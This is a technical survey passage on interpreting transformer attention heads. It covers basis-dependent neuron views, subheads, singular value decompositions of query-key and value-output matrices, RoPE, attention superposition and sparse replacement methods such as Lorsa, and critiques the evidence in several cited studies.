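*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented a tool for displaying attention in GPT-2 and BERT. Its "neuron view" multiplies each coordinate of a query by the matching coordinate of a key and colours each product. The products sum to the dot product, so each one seems to show how much a single "neuron" contributes to the score.

Vig's example is head 10 in layer 1 of GPT-2 small, a head whose attention fades gradually with distance. Its query is nearly the same at every token except the first, so its attention pattern hardly depends on the text. The product of query and key falls at a few coordinates as the key gets further away, and Vig concludes that these coordinates are mostly responsible for the fading. An engineer could alter them to control how far back the head attends, perhaps further for a scientific text than for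 a children's story.

GPT-2 does not use RoPE, so any invertible M can redistribute these products. Suppose a head of dimension 2 always has the query (1, 2), and its keys at three increasing distances are (3, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0). The table shows the products before and after we apply the earlier M with rows (1, 0) and (−2, 1).

| Key | Dot product | Stored products | Products after M |
|---|---|---|---|
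| Near | 5 | 3 and 2 | 5 and 0 |
| Middle | 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 0 |
| Far | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

In the stored weights, coordinate 1 accounts for the drop from 5 to 3 and coordinate 2 for the drop from 3 to 1. After the transform, coordinate 1 accounts for both drops. Whenever a head's queries are all equal, one choice of M puts the whole score in a single coordinate, and another spreads it almost evenly over all 64. The number of coordinates that produce the drop therefore depends on the basis in which the checkpoint stores the weights.

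The near-constant query q corresponds to a canonical direction in the residual stream, W_K^T q. Shrinking every query by the same factor would also make the attention fade more slowly, and would have the same effect in every equivalent set of weights.

### Subheads

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, split W_OV and W_QK each into a sum of d_h rank-one matrices. Each matrix in the sum for W_OV is the outer product of a column of W_O and the matching row of W_V, and each one for W_QK is the outer product of matching rows of W_Q and W_K. They call these rows and columns subheads. To interpret a subhead, they take its dot product with every token's embedding and list the tokens with the highest results. They report that in GPT-2 medium, the two subheads in a pair tend to produce related tokens.

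Related pairs are weak evidence for the stored coordinates, because rotated coordinates can give equally related pairs. Suppose one pair in a head reads "Paris" and writes "France", and another reads "Rome" and writes "Italy". If we rotate the head's values by 45 degrees, one new pair reads both cities and writes both countries, while the other reads the difference between the cities and writes the difference between the countries. The rotation leaves W_OV unchanged, and each new pair is as closely related as the old ones.

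Dar and colleagues also ran the model on 60 film reviews and selected the most active subheads in each layer. These subheads shared more of their top 100 tokens with the stream vector at that point than with a randomly chosen stream vector. The activity of a value-output pair is one coordinate of the head's averaged value r_i. Some analysts call this coordinate an attention neuron. A free transform N changes which coordinates are large and which tokens they write, so the overlap also depends on the stored weights.

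Dar and colleagues' analysis of whole heads is more reliable, because its scores don't depend on the choice of basis. If the columns of a matrix E are the token embeddings, the table E^T W_OV E gives a score for every pair of input and output tokens. N cancels inside W_OV, and a shared rotation of the stream cancels against E. With these tables, they found heads that link words by gender, geography or spelling. They chose the examples by hand, so the examples show that such heads exist but not how common they are.

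Dar and colleagues compare subheads to MLP neurons, each of which also has an input vector and an output vector. But an activation function acts on each MLP neuron separately, and a standard head has no equivalent. The comparison would hold for value-output pairs in a model with elementwise gates on its head outputs.

### What the singular value decomposition fixes

The singular value decomposition also writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, but it requires their directions to be orthogonal:

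W_QK = σ_1 a_1 b_1^T + σ_2 a_2 b_2^T + …

The vectors a_k have length one and are orthogonal to each other, as are the vectors b_k. The singular values σ_k are positive and run from largest to smallest. Piece k contributes

σ_k (a_k · x_i)(b_k · x_j) / √d_h

to the attention score, so a_k is a direction that matters in the reading token and b_k is its partner in the attended token. For W_OV, b_k is a direction the head reads and a_k is the direction it writes in response.

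M and N leave W_QK and W_OV unchanged, so they also leave the singular directions unchanged. A shared rotation of the stream turns these directions and the stream vectors together, which preserves every dot product in the formula. The decomposition is also useful for compression, because keeping only the r largest pieces gives the closest matrix of rank r, as measured by the sum of squared differences between entries.

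The result is still not quite unique. We can reverse a_k and b_k together, so the sign of a token's activation along a_k alone is arbitrary, although the sign of the piece's contribution is meaningful. If two singular values are equal, we can also rotate both pairs of directions together. If they are nearly equal, a slight change in the weights can rotate the directions by a large angle.

Singular directions can also differ from the features a head uses because they must be orthogonal, while the features need not be. Suppose a head matches each of the features f = (1, 0) and g = (0.6, 0.8) with itself, equally strongly, so that W_QK = f f^T + g g^T. Its singular directions lie along f + g and f − g, with singular values 1.6 and 0.4, so neither direction lies along f or g.

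### Gains and rotations

Whether two directions are orthogonal depends on how we measure angles in the stream. RMSNorm provides a natural measure because it permits only rotations, but learned gains complicate this measure. Doubling one coordinate's gain and halving the matching column of every matrix that reads that coordinate changes the stored W_QK but leaves the function unchanged.

For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has its top singular direction at 45 degrees to the first axis. Multiplying gains of 2 and 1 into both sides gives the rows (8, 2) and (2, 2) and moves the top direction to 17 degrees. An analyst should multiply the gains into the weights before decomposing them, so that the result doesn't depend on how the model stores its gains. For GPT-2, the analyst should also remove the part of the weights that responds only to the average of the coordinates, because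 LayerNorm subtracts that average.

RoPE causes a larger problem for W_QK, because the score matrix W_Q^T R_Δ^T W_K changes with distance. For example, suppose a head has one rotary plane, and W_Q and W_K both have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). At distance zero, the score matrix has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), so the first axis dominates. After a quarter turn, its rows are (0, 2) and (−2, 0), both singular values are 2, and no direction stands out. After a half turn, the score matrix is the negative of the one at distance zero.

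No single set of singular directions describes a RoPE head's query-key interaction at every distance between tokens, but the head's rotary planes already provide a canonical way to divide it. Singular directions can still summarise a group of planes that rotate very slowly, if the text is too short for them to turn much. They can also be used for W_OV, because RoPE does not rotate values.

### Several functions in one head

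Trained heads may not use their singular directions, but *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) lists several earlier studies that relied on the idea that they do. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that heads in different layers communicate through low-rank subspaces built from singular vectors. Pan and colleagues (2024) treated the paired singular vectors of W_QK in image models as interacting features.

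In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) applied the decomposition to every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small. They gave each singular direction a mask between 0 and 1 that scales its contribution. They trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while making the masks as small as possible.

In the main task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The trained masks removed 91 per cent of the directions, and accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70. In a task that required "he" or "she", the masks removed 97 per cent, and accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.75.

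The selected directions preserved the predictions better than random directions or those with the largest singular values, so the size of a direction's singular value is a poor guide to its importance for a task. A mask trained in any basis should beat a random selection from that basis, so this result does not show that singular directions are better units than others. A stronger test would be to train the same masks on other decompositions of the same W_QK and W_OV.

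Ahmad and colleagues also looked inside head 6 of layer 9, which earlier work called a name mover because it attends to names and copies them. They describe different functions for three of its query-key directions:

- Direction 1 gives the first token of the text values 20 to 25 times larger than later tokens.
- Direction 7 separates people and things from actions. It contributes 3.5 on average for words such as "Jerry" and −4.4 for words such as "went".
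- Direction 28 responds to names, with values of 4.1 to 5.7 for first mentions and 0.2 to 1.9 for words such as "the" and "to".

The description of direction 28 is approximate. Repeated names have values between 2.1 and 3.7, while the word "and" has values between 2.9 and 3.9. Direction 1 is not specific to this head, since Ahmad and colleagues found the same behaviour in other heads and tasks.

Their handling of biases introduces another arbitrary choice. They append a constant 1 to each stream vector so that one larger matrix can hold both weights and biases. This matrix includes the key bias b_K, even though b_K has no effect on GPT-2's attention patterns. In the smallest case, where the stream and the head both have dimension 1, the key-side singular direction is proportional to (b_K, W_K). Raising b_K from 0 to the value of W_K turns this direction by 45 degrees while the attention pattern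 stays the same. Setting the key bias to zero before the decomposition would avoid this.

### Changing pronouns with a few numbers

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether value-output directions cause the model's answers on the pronoun task. When an attended token activates a direction, the head writes a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the input. Some of these vectors favour "he" and related words, and others favour "she".

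A direction can favour gendered words without helping to choose between them. One direction in layer 11 strongly favours feminine words and has a singular value of 22.07, more than twice those of the other gender-related directions listed. But its average activation is nearly the same in masculine contexts (0.755) as in feminine ones (0.774), so the trained mask removes it almost entirely.

In the intervention, they replaced the activations of the gender-related directions with their averages from prompts of the opposite gender. They then added the resulting change, multiplied by a scale factor in some runs, to the final stream vector. The table shows how many of the model's predictions switched.

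| Scale factor | "he" changed to "she" | "she" changed to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Only the amplified intervention flips pronouns with the "perfect accuracy" that Ahmad and colleagues report. The unamplified swap, which works well only one way, is the better measure of what the directions normally do, because adding a large enough vector that favours "she" would produce "she" even if the model never used that vector to choose a pronoun.

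### When features and singular directions should match

Franco and colleagues studied a toy model in which the true features are known. Each token is a sum of randomly chosen feature vectors. The model learns these vectors together with one attention head. One part of the training loss rewards recovering which features are present, and the other rewards attending when a chosen feature in the query meets its partner in the key.

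With 20 features in 10 dimensions and one chosen pair, the top singular directions of W_QK lined up with that pair after training. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 chosen pairs, all 40 features in those pairs lined up with singular directions. In runs with four pairs, the average cosine between features and their singular directions was at least 0.997 across five random seeds. Some pairs did not line up when features were very rare or the head had only four dimensions. When there were more pairs than head dimensions, the weakest pairs shared the last singular direction.

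In the multi-pair runs, each pair had a different target strength, which avoids equal singular values. If several orthogonal pairs had the same target strength, a perfectly trained head would have equal singular values for them, and the decomposition could return any rotated mixture of those pairs.

Franco and colleagues also prove when a match should occur for a single pair. With fixed features, let x be the chosen query feature and y the chosen key feature. Training then gives a W_QK proportional to

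(S_X^-1 x)(S_Y^-1 y)^T

where S_X is the sum of f f^T over all query features f, and S_Y is the same sum over key features. Since this matrix also generates the target attention patterns, the theorem shows that training recovers the target and no other matrix.

The inverse matrices correct for overlap between features. If the only query features are x = (1, 0) and f = (0.6, 0.8), the query-side singular direction is (0.8, −0.6). It is orthogonal to f, so it detects x without responding to f, but it lies 37 degrees from x. The singular direction is therefore the direction the head uses to detect the feature, and it can differ from the direction that represents the feature in the stream.

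The two coincide when the features are isotropic, meaning they spread equally in all directions, because S_X is then a multiple of the identity. A further theorem limits the angle between them when the spread is nearly equal. If query and key features deviate from isotropy by the same amount, the theorem allows any angle once the deviation exceeds about 11 per cent in some direction. Features in real models may well deviate more than this, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that uneven features could affect some singular directions.

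Another theorem helps explain why several features can match at once. If one pair of features already matches the head's singular directions, a penalty on overlap between features pushes a second pair to be orthogonal to the first. In the toy model, the features and the head therefore adapt to each other.

### The test on Pythia and GPT-2

Franco and colleagues could not observe the true features in language models, so they tested a consequence of the match. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, a few singular directions should account for most of the score. They measured how far the score for the attended token exceeded the average for the other tokens, and split this difference into the contribution from each singular direction.

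On one prompt about Simon giving a basketball to Andrew, the contributions in 12 Pythia-160M heads became more concentrated as training progressed. By the end, one to four directions were typically enough to reach the full difference. The largest contributions often came from directions with small singular values. In GPT-2, a few directions were also enough for most heads on the same kind of task.

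That count can overstate concentration because contributions can be negative. If four directions contribute 5, 4, −4 and −3, the total is 2, and the first direction alone exceeds it. Their other measure avoids this problem by using absolute values. The contributions also became more concentrated during training by that measure.

As a control, they randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, and the concentration disappeared. But this produces a different matrix, whose scores are different and may no longer depend on the parts of the stream that matter. A closer comparison would keep W_QK fixed and change only how we split it. The balanced factors that weight decay favours give a different split for each rotation R. If, across many prompts, the singular directions concentrate the scores more than random choices of R do, this would favour them over other valid splits.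 One prompt is not enough, because for any one query and key we can choose an M that puts the whole score into a single coordinate.

Pythia also uses RoPE, which rotates a quarter of each head's query and key coordinates. Franco and colleagues do not mention this rotation, and their single W_QK gives the exact scores only when the query and key are at the same position. The GPT-2 result is unaffected because GPT-2 does not use RoPE.

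### Starting from the inputs

Decomposing the weights alone cannot show which directions real inputs use. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) examines RoPE heads whose attention forms diagonal stripes because each token attends to others at a fixed distance. Before rotation, the queries and keys of these heads lie almost along one direction, although the weight matrices and the stream vectors both have much higher rank. The near-constant queries result from how the weights act on these inputs, so the singular values of the weights would overstate how much the head's queries vary on text.

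Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from queries and keys instead. To study a feature, they compare keys k⁺ that match the query on that feature with keys k⁻ that do not, while holding other features constant. They average the products of queries and keys in each case and subtract:

ΔC = E[q (k⁺)^T] − E[q (k⁻)^T]

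The singular value decomposition of this d_h × d_h matrix gives one subspace for the feature in the queries and another in the keys.

In a toy task, a head had to find one of 16 tokens by matching two hidden variables. When the head had more dimensions than the two variables needed together, the method recovered each variable's number of dimensions. Swapping the original and target keys' components in both subspaces moved all the attention from the original token to the target, while swapping them in random subspaces of the same size had much less effect. When the head had too few dimensions, it compressed the variables together and the method no longer recovered their sizes.

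Free transforms affect only part of this method. In a model without RoPE, M changes ΔC to M ΔC M^-1. The rank stays the same, and the two subspaces transform with the queries and keys. But the singular values change, and Lee and colleagues estimate the rank by counting how many of them account for 99 per cent of the sum of their squares. Their intervention also uses perpendicular projection, which only rotations preserve. No M changes the sum of ΔC's diagonal entries, because it equals the average difference in dot product between matching and non-matching keys.

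Lee and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B to find subspaces for categories of words and for links between items in a text. They emphasise that the analyst defines the feature by choosing the comparison. In the toy task, the heads divided each variable into its independent components, so they used units smaller than the chosen feature.

We could also decompose the attention scores directly. We would put the scores of many reading tokens for a common set of keys in a table, with one row per reading token. We would then subtract each row's average, which doesn't affect the softmax, and apply the singular value decomposition. The result does not depend on M, the gains or how we measure angles in the stream, but it does depend on the chosen texts and, in a RoPE model, on the positions of the tokens.

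### Justified and convenient uses

Singular directions are a justified choice for describing or compressing W_OV if the analyst first multiplies in the normalisation gains and the singular values are well separated. The same holds for W_QK in models without RoPE. In both cases, the directions describe the matrix and don't necessarily correspond to features.

An analyst needs evidence from the model's inputs and outputs to call a direction a feature or a function of the head. The direction should respond to the same property on new text, and removing it should have the predicted effect at its normal strength. The singular directions should also do better on these tests than other splits of the same matrix. The studies of GPT-2 and Pythia provide some of this evidence but don't make the comparison with other splits, so for now singular directions are a convenient place to look for a head's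 functions.

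## Do functions line up with heads?

Each head has its own softmax, so a different set of heads cannot reproduce a typical layer exactly. This makes heads real parts of the model, but training could still give one head several unrelated functions or spread one function across several heads.

### Evidence for heads

We have good reason to expect functions to line up with heads, because moving information requires an attention pattern that selects the right tokens, and each head has one pattern. Heads also add their outputs to the residual stream separately, so an experimenter can remove one head's output and see what the model can no longer do.

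Induction heads are the best-known example. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again later, an induction head attends from the second "Harry" to "Potter" and makes "Potter" more likely as the next token. Olsson and colleagues described these heads in models of several sizes in 2022. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each of the 144 heads in Pythia-160M contributes to this behaviour. One head in layer 5 scored 4.00, and the next highest score was 0.89. Two heads scored below −1, so they worked against induction.

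Heads that look redundant can also do different things. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. Head 5 responds when a single token repeats, while head 1 mostly attends to "C" only after a longer match, such as "A B C … A B". When they replaced the second "A" in real examples with a random token, head 1's average attention to "C" fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but head 5's was still 0.43.

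Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found similar specialisation in a larger model, Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One set of heads detects that the colour fits when the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, and another set detects the mismatch when it is asked whether a banana is red. The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Changing the colour features that these heads receive flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No", and amplifying the output of just one head could also flip it.

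Induction in the same model involves more heads. Given a text about visiting Aunt Sally that ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". To prevent this, Kamath and colleagues had to alter the input to roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. They suspect that later heads take over when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. They warn that their labels describe what a head does on one prompt, and that the head probably has other roles on other prompts.

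### Heads with several functions

Kissane and colleagues estimate that at least 90 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 Small are polysemantic, meaning that they perform several unrelated functions. To reach this figure, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer's stacked head results, the vectors r^1 to r^12 before the output matrix. The autoencoder learns a 768-number direction d_f for each feature f. Each direction splits into 12 slices of 64 numbers, one per head, and the share of the feature that belongs to head h is

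‖d_f^h‖ / Σ_g ‖d_f^g‖

For each of the 144 heads, they inspected the ten features with the largest shares. In 14 heads, all ten were closely related. The other 130 heads, or about 90 per cent, had features that seemed to serve at least two tasks.

Kissane and colleagues checked one of these heads without using the autoencoder. Head 2 in layer 10 seemed both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and to complete the random-looking characters at the end of web links. They built a test set for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 2 raised the loss most on both test sets.

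This confirms that one head is polysemantic, but the estimate for all 144 depends on human judgements about which features are related. A head that follows one general rule could produce ten features that look unrelated, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed such patterns. They may also have missed other functions of the remaining 14 heads, because they inspected only ten features for each. The claim that at least 90 per cent of the heads are polysemantic is therefore too strong.

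The ranking of features also depends on the free transform N. Suppose feature A has slices of length 2 in head 1 and 1 in head 2, while feature B has slices of length 2 in head 1 and 1.5 in head 3. Head 1's share is 0.67 for A and 0.57 for B. Doubling head 2's values and halving its output weights leaves the model unchanged, but head 1's share of A falls to 0.50, so B now ranks higher. Multiplying each slice by the head's output matrix before measuring its length would remove this dependence on N.

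The figure also comes from a single 2019 model with 124 million parameters and neither RoPE nor shared keys, so it should not be used as an estimate for current models. He et al. cite an earlier write-up of the inspection as a failure to interpret more than 90 per cent of GPT-2's heads. This differs from what Kissane et al. claim, because they call a head polysemantic when they can recognise more than one function in it.

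### Toy models of attention superposition

A layer might also perform more functions than it has heads by spreading each function over several heads. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan proposed this idea, attention superposition, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). The idea extends the argument of *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

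They trained small one-layer models on skip-trigrams, rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict C". All the rules shared the same A. For example, token 0 predicts 4 when followed later by token 1, and 5 when followed later by token 2. A head that attends to token 0 writes the same vector in both cases, because its value-output matrix acts only on the attended token, so one head cannot follow both rules by attending to token 0. When there were more rules than heads, the trained models spread each rule over at least two heads.

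However, two heads are enough for many such rules. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Conerly, Jermyn and Olah explain how a simpler two-head model solves the task:

1. Head 0 always attends to the current token and predicts whatever would follow if token 0 had appeared. At token 1, it predicts 4.
2. If token 0 did appear, head 1 attends to it and writes nothing.
3. If token 0 did not appear, head 1 attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of head 0, cancelling the prediction.

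One head copies and the other cancels when necessary. Described this way, the task has two functions for two heads, so neither head has to perform more than one. The task seemed to need more heads only because the researchers counted each rule as a separate function. They write that they are no longer certain that "attention head superposition" is the best description. Their trained models did not divide the work this cleanly, because each head took a share of the rules. But a function can be spread over several heads even when there are enough heads for each function to have its own.

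Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a later toy model that avoids this ambiguity, because the functions are known in advance and outnumber the heads. The experimenters created five "true" heads with random attention patterns and random value-output matrices, both sparse. They then trained a 2 × 5 mixing matrix to compress the five patterns into two, using the same matrix to compress the five value-output matrices. If m_h is the column of the mixing matrix for true head h, the compressed layer computes

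Σ_h Σ_g (m_h · m_g) A^h W_OV^g

where each pattern A^h selects the tokens to which W_OV^g applies. A perfect copy would need m_h · m_g to be 1 when h = g and 0 otherwise. Five vectors in a plane cannot all be orthogonal, so some patterns must act on the wrong value-output matrices. Training arranged the five columns in a geometric pattern similar to those in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

The formula also suggests why the model usually did not show superposition when the value-output matrices were dense. A mismatched term does no harm if W_OV^g reads nothing from the tokens that A^h selects. With sparse matrices this happens often, but a dense matrix reads something from almost every token.

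This model shows that a shortage of heads can produce superposition, but it leaves out how real heads form their patterns. The experimenters supplied the five patterns and allowed any linear mixture of them. In a real layer, each pattern must come from a softmax over the head's own scores.

Keeping functions in separate heads can also reduce interference between them. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) constructs layers that limit interference by assigning different relations between tokens to different heads, for cases with far more features than stream dimensions.

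### Evidence from a language model

In *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 Anthropic update, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for attention superposition in an 18-layer language model. They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments discussed at a lab meeting.

Their main tool was the multi-token transcoder, a network that predicts a layer's output from its input using learned features. Each feature measures something at every token and then moves the result with a weighted combination of the layer's attention patterns. If a_j is the feature's activity at token j and c_h is the weight it gives to head h, its activity at the reading position is

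z_i = Σ_j (Σ_h c_h A^h_ij) a_j

The feature writes a fixed vector multiplied by z_i. Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features. Many features had clear attention patterns, and those that performed induction relied mainly on known induction heads.

For comparison, they trained transcoders in which each feature could use only one head. These transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features per token to reach the same error. The features also looked worse and more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens.

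This is good evidence that several heads often contribute to one function, but weaker evidence for superposition in the strict sense. If two heads perform the same function with slightly different patterns, as the induction heads in GPT-2 do, a one-head transcoder may need a separate feature for each head. The number of active features could then double even if the layer has no more functions than heads.

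Heads often overlap in this way. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability notes, described a set of heads that all write basketball words when a basketball feature is active, and baseball or tennis words for features of those sports. In long texts, heads may also select largely the same tokens. *Less Is More* (2025) finds that the 4,000 most-attended tokens overlap substantially across all 32 heads in layers of Qwen3-8B. But two heads can still weight the shared tokens very differently. *ProxyAttn* (2025) reports similar overlap but large differences in how sharply heads concentrate their attention.

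#### Features that span several layers

Jermyn and colleagues also looked for features shared between layers 4 and 10, which contained the clearest induction heads. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of both layers together and compared it with separate autoencoders for each layer. At the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features. They take this as significant evidence that attention features span layers.

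The result may have a simpler explanation. Both layers compute their values from the same residual stream, and a feature written before layer 4 may still be there at layer 10. A joint autoencoder can then describe that feature once instead of twice, even if the two layers use it for unrelated purposes. The result therefore shows that the layers read some of the same information, but not that they carry out a function together.

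#### Attempts that failed

In their most ambitious approach, Jermyn and colleagues trained a replacement layer with many heads and low-rank matrices, so that each new head would be one attention feature. Some of the heads followed recognisable skip-trigrams or seemed to perform induction, but the results were messy. They blame training difficulties they could not resolve, and think the approach could still work.

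In another attempt to explain why heads attend where they do, Jermyn and colleagues split a head's scores into a sum of features, each pairing one query direction with one key direction. A small number of active features did not reproduce the attention patterns accurately. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of what the method captured, and adding more did not reduce the error. They suspect that one-dimensional pairs are too simple for the task.

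They also expected features to fall into two distinct groups, those that move a single piece of information and those that copy a great deal. Instead, clusters of features with similar head weights came in a continuous range of sizes.

### A shared function still needs several softmaxes

When a feature spans several heads, each head still computes its own attention pattern, and the feature can only combine the results. If two heads attend to three tokens with weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), subtracting the second from the first gives (0.6, 0, −0.6). A single head could never have this pattern, because a softmax cannot produce negative weights. Jermyn and colleagues found features that attend positively to the current token and negatively to the one before.

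It also means we cannot explain such a feature by adding up its heads' scores. Suppose one head scores two tokens (4, 0) and another scores them (0, 2). Their attention patterns are about (0.98, 0.02) and (0.12, 0.88), which average to (0.55, 0.45). Averaging the scores first gives (2, 1), which the softmax turns into (0.73, 0.27). To explain where the feature attends, we have to explain each head separately.

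### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

He and colleagues had more success with a replacement layer, which they call Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. It works as follows.

1. Lorsa replaces the original heads with thousands of new ones that receive the same input. Each new head computes queries, keys and an attention pattern in the usual way. To save parameters, a group of 64 or 128 heads shares one set of query and key weights.
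2. Each head's value is a single number, v_j = w_v · x_j.
3. The head averages these numbers with its attention weights: z_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
4. At each position, Lorsa keeps the K heads with the largest z_i and ignores the others.
5. Each remaining head writes z_i w_o, where w_o is a fixed direction of length one, and Lorsa adds these vectors together.

Training minimises the squared difference between this sum and the original layer's output. The table gives the sizes for the two models He and colleagues studied.

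| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| New heads | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| New heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, relative to the original | 8 times | 8 times |

Many of the new heads perform narrower versions of known functions. In Pythia, one performs induction only for the word "you", and others do so for surnames or abbreviations. In Llama, six heads handle the operands of "36+62=". For the first number, one head responds to values from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

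He and colleagues also tested how well a language model could describe each new head and use the description to predict its behaviour. In 24 comparisons with sparse autoencoder features, the new heads scored higher in six and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15.

To trace the new heads back to the original ones, they counted how many original heads it takes to account for 90 per cent of a new head's output. In Pythia, it took one original head for about half of the new heads, two for a quarter, and three or more for the rest. (The main text says that about 25 per cent of the new heads are spread over several original heads, which does not match this breakdown.) The threshold is strict, since a new head that gets 85 per cent of its output from one original head counts as spread.

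#### The remaining error

Lorsa only approximates the original layer. In a test of different starting weights, it left 11.2 to 12.4 per cent of the output variance unexplained. Its error is generally larger than that of a sparse autoencoder of the same size, though the autoencoder has the easier task of reproducing a vector it receives as input. Most of the new heads are also inactive. Autoencoders trained on attention outputs have the same problem, and *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) describes the low dimension of those outputs as a challenge for both methods.

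The same test suggests that the original attention patterns are still important. Unexplained variance was 12.4 per cent when Lorsa had to keep the original query and key weights, and only slightly lower, at 11.2 per cent, when it could adjust them. He and colleagues conclude that Lorsa learns something that the original weights do not contain. But the original layer produces its output with exactly those weights, so they must be sufficient. More likely, slightly different patterns help Lorsa work within its limit on active heads.

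Performance also fell sharply when Lorsa had fewer sets of query and key weights than the layer had heads, or when its queries and keys had fewer dimensions than the original ones. A layer with 12 heads seems to need at least 12 distinct ways of choosing tokens, which supports treating heads as units on the query-key side. On the value side, Lorsa uses smaller units than heads, and each head's contribution can be split in many ways.

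### Tracing scores to pairs of features

Multi-token transcoders take the attention patterns as given. Kamath and colleagues explain the scores behind them with query-key attribution. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, which writes the stream vector at position i as

x_i = Σ_f a_f(i) u_f + b + e_i

where a_f(i) is the activity of feature f, u_f is its direction, b is a constant and e_i is the remaining error. Substituting this into the score for a head without RoPE gives

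s_ij = Σ_f Σ_g a_f(i) a_g(j) (u_f^T W_QK u_g) / √d_h + terms containing b or e

Each term in the double sum shows how much one feature of the reading token and one feature of the attended token contribute together. An analyst can sort the terms by size to find the most important pairs.

For example, when a text about Aunt Mary Sue ends with "Aunt Mary", Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sue". Two kinds of feature pair contribute strongly. A feature for "Mary" at the reading token matches a feature for "the token after Mary", and a feature for names of aunts and uncles matches itself. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the aunt-and-uncle feature, contribute little. So the head uses at least two separate criteria to choose the token, just as the singular directions of GPT-2's name mover appeared to serve different functions.

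The next step is to find out which heads carry information between features. If feature s at an earlier token influences feature t in the next layer, head h contributes

a_s a_t (u_t^T W_OV^h u_s) A^h

where A^h is the head's attention from the later token to the earlier one. Kamath and colleagues link features only between adjacent layers because the number of routes grows very quickly otherwise. With 12 heads per layer, information can take 13³ = 2,197 routes through three layers, since it can pass through any head or bypass the layer.

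Both formulas contain only W_QK and W_OV, so the free transforms M and N leave them unchanged. The results do depend on the autoencoder, since a different set of features would give a different list of pairs. In RoPE models, the formula for the scores also needs the rotation for the distance between the two tokens.

Kamath and colleagues point out that their method explains the attention scores but not the attention pattern, which also depends on the scores of competing tokens. Some large terms may not affect the pattern. Without RoPE, for example, a term that pairs a query feature with the constant b cancels in the softmax, as the key bias does. Subtracting each term's average over the attended tokens would remove such terms.

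### Units of the model or of the method

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and Lorsa are all trained to produce descriptions in which few units are active at once, and this affects what they find. If two heads usually contribute together, training favours a single unit that covers both, because it uses one active unit instead of two. The spread that He and colleagues measured could therefore come partly from Lorsa's limit on active heads.

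The same limit also determines how Lorsa splits the values within a group. He et al. note that a group of new heads with shared query and key weights is almost identical to an ordinary head, except for the sparsity rule. This rule compares the value coordinates one by one, which excludes most choices of the free transform N, so it creates a privileged basis that the original head did not have.

One way to test whether a unit belongs to the model is to use it to predict something that can be checked without the method that found it. Kissane and colleagues did this for the Mary-and-John task that Ahmad and colleagues also used. Earlier work had found that some heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, John, but had not identified the signal. From the autoencoder features, Kissane and colleagues hypothesized that it records whether the name first appeared before or after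 the word "and".

To check this, they replaced the attention outputs at the repeated name in layers 5 and 6, the two layers that contain the induction heads, with outputs from altered sentences. Changing the names and adding filler text, while keeping the order around "and", preserved 93 per cent of the model's preference for the correct name. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model uses the distinction, but the autoencoder's directions may not be the only way to represent it.

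If the units are real, there should also be a definite number of them. In artificial data with known features, Anthropic found that dictionaries with the correct number of features gave the best trade-off between error and the information needed to describe the result. A similar result in a real model would suggest that the features exist independently of the method. But in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, Anthropic found no clear turning point in the error as the number of features grew.

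A direct control would be to train Lorsa several times on the same layer, varying the random seed and the number of Lorsa heads that can be active. Units that belong to the model should reappear with the same contributions from the original heads. Another control would be to apply Lorsa to a layer in which each head is known to perform one function. If many units still spanned several heads, the spread would come from Lorsa.

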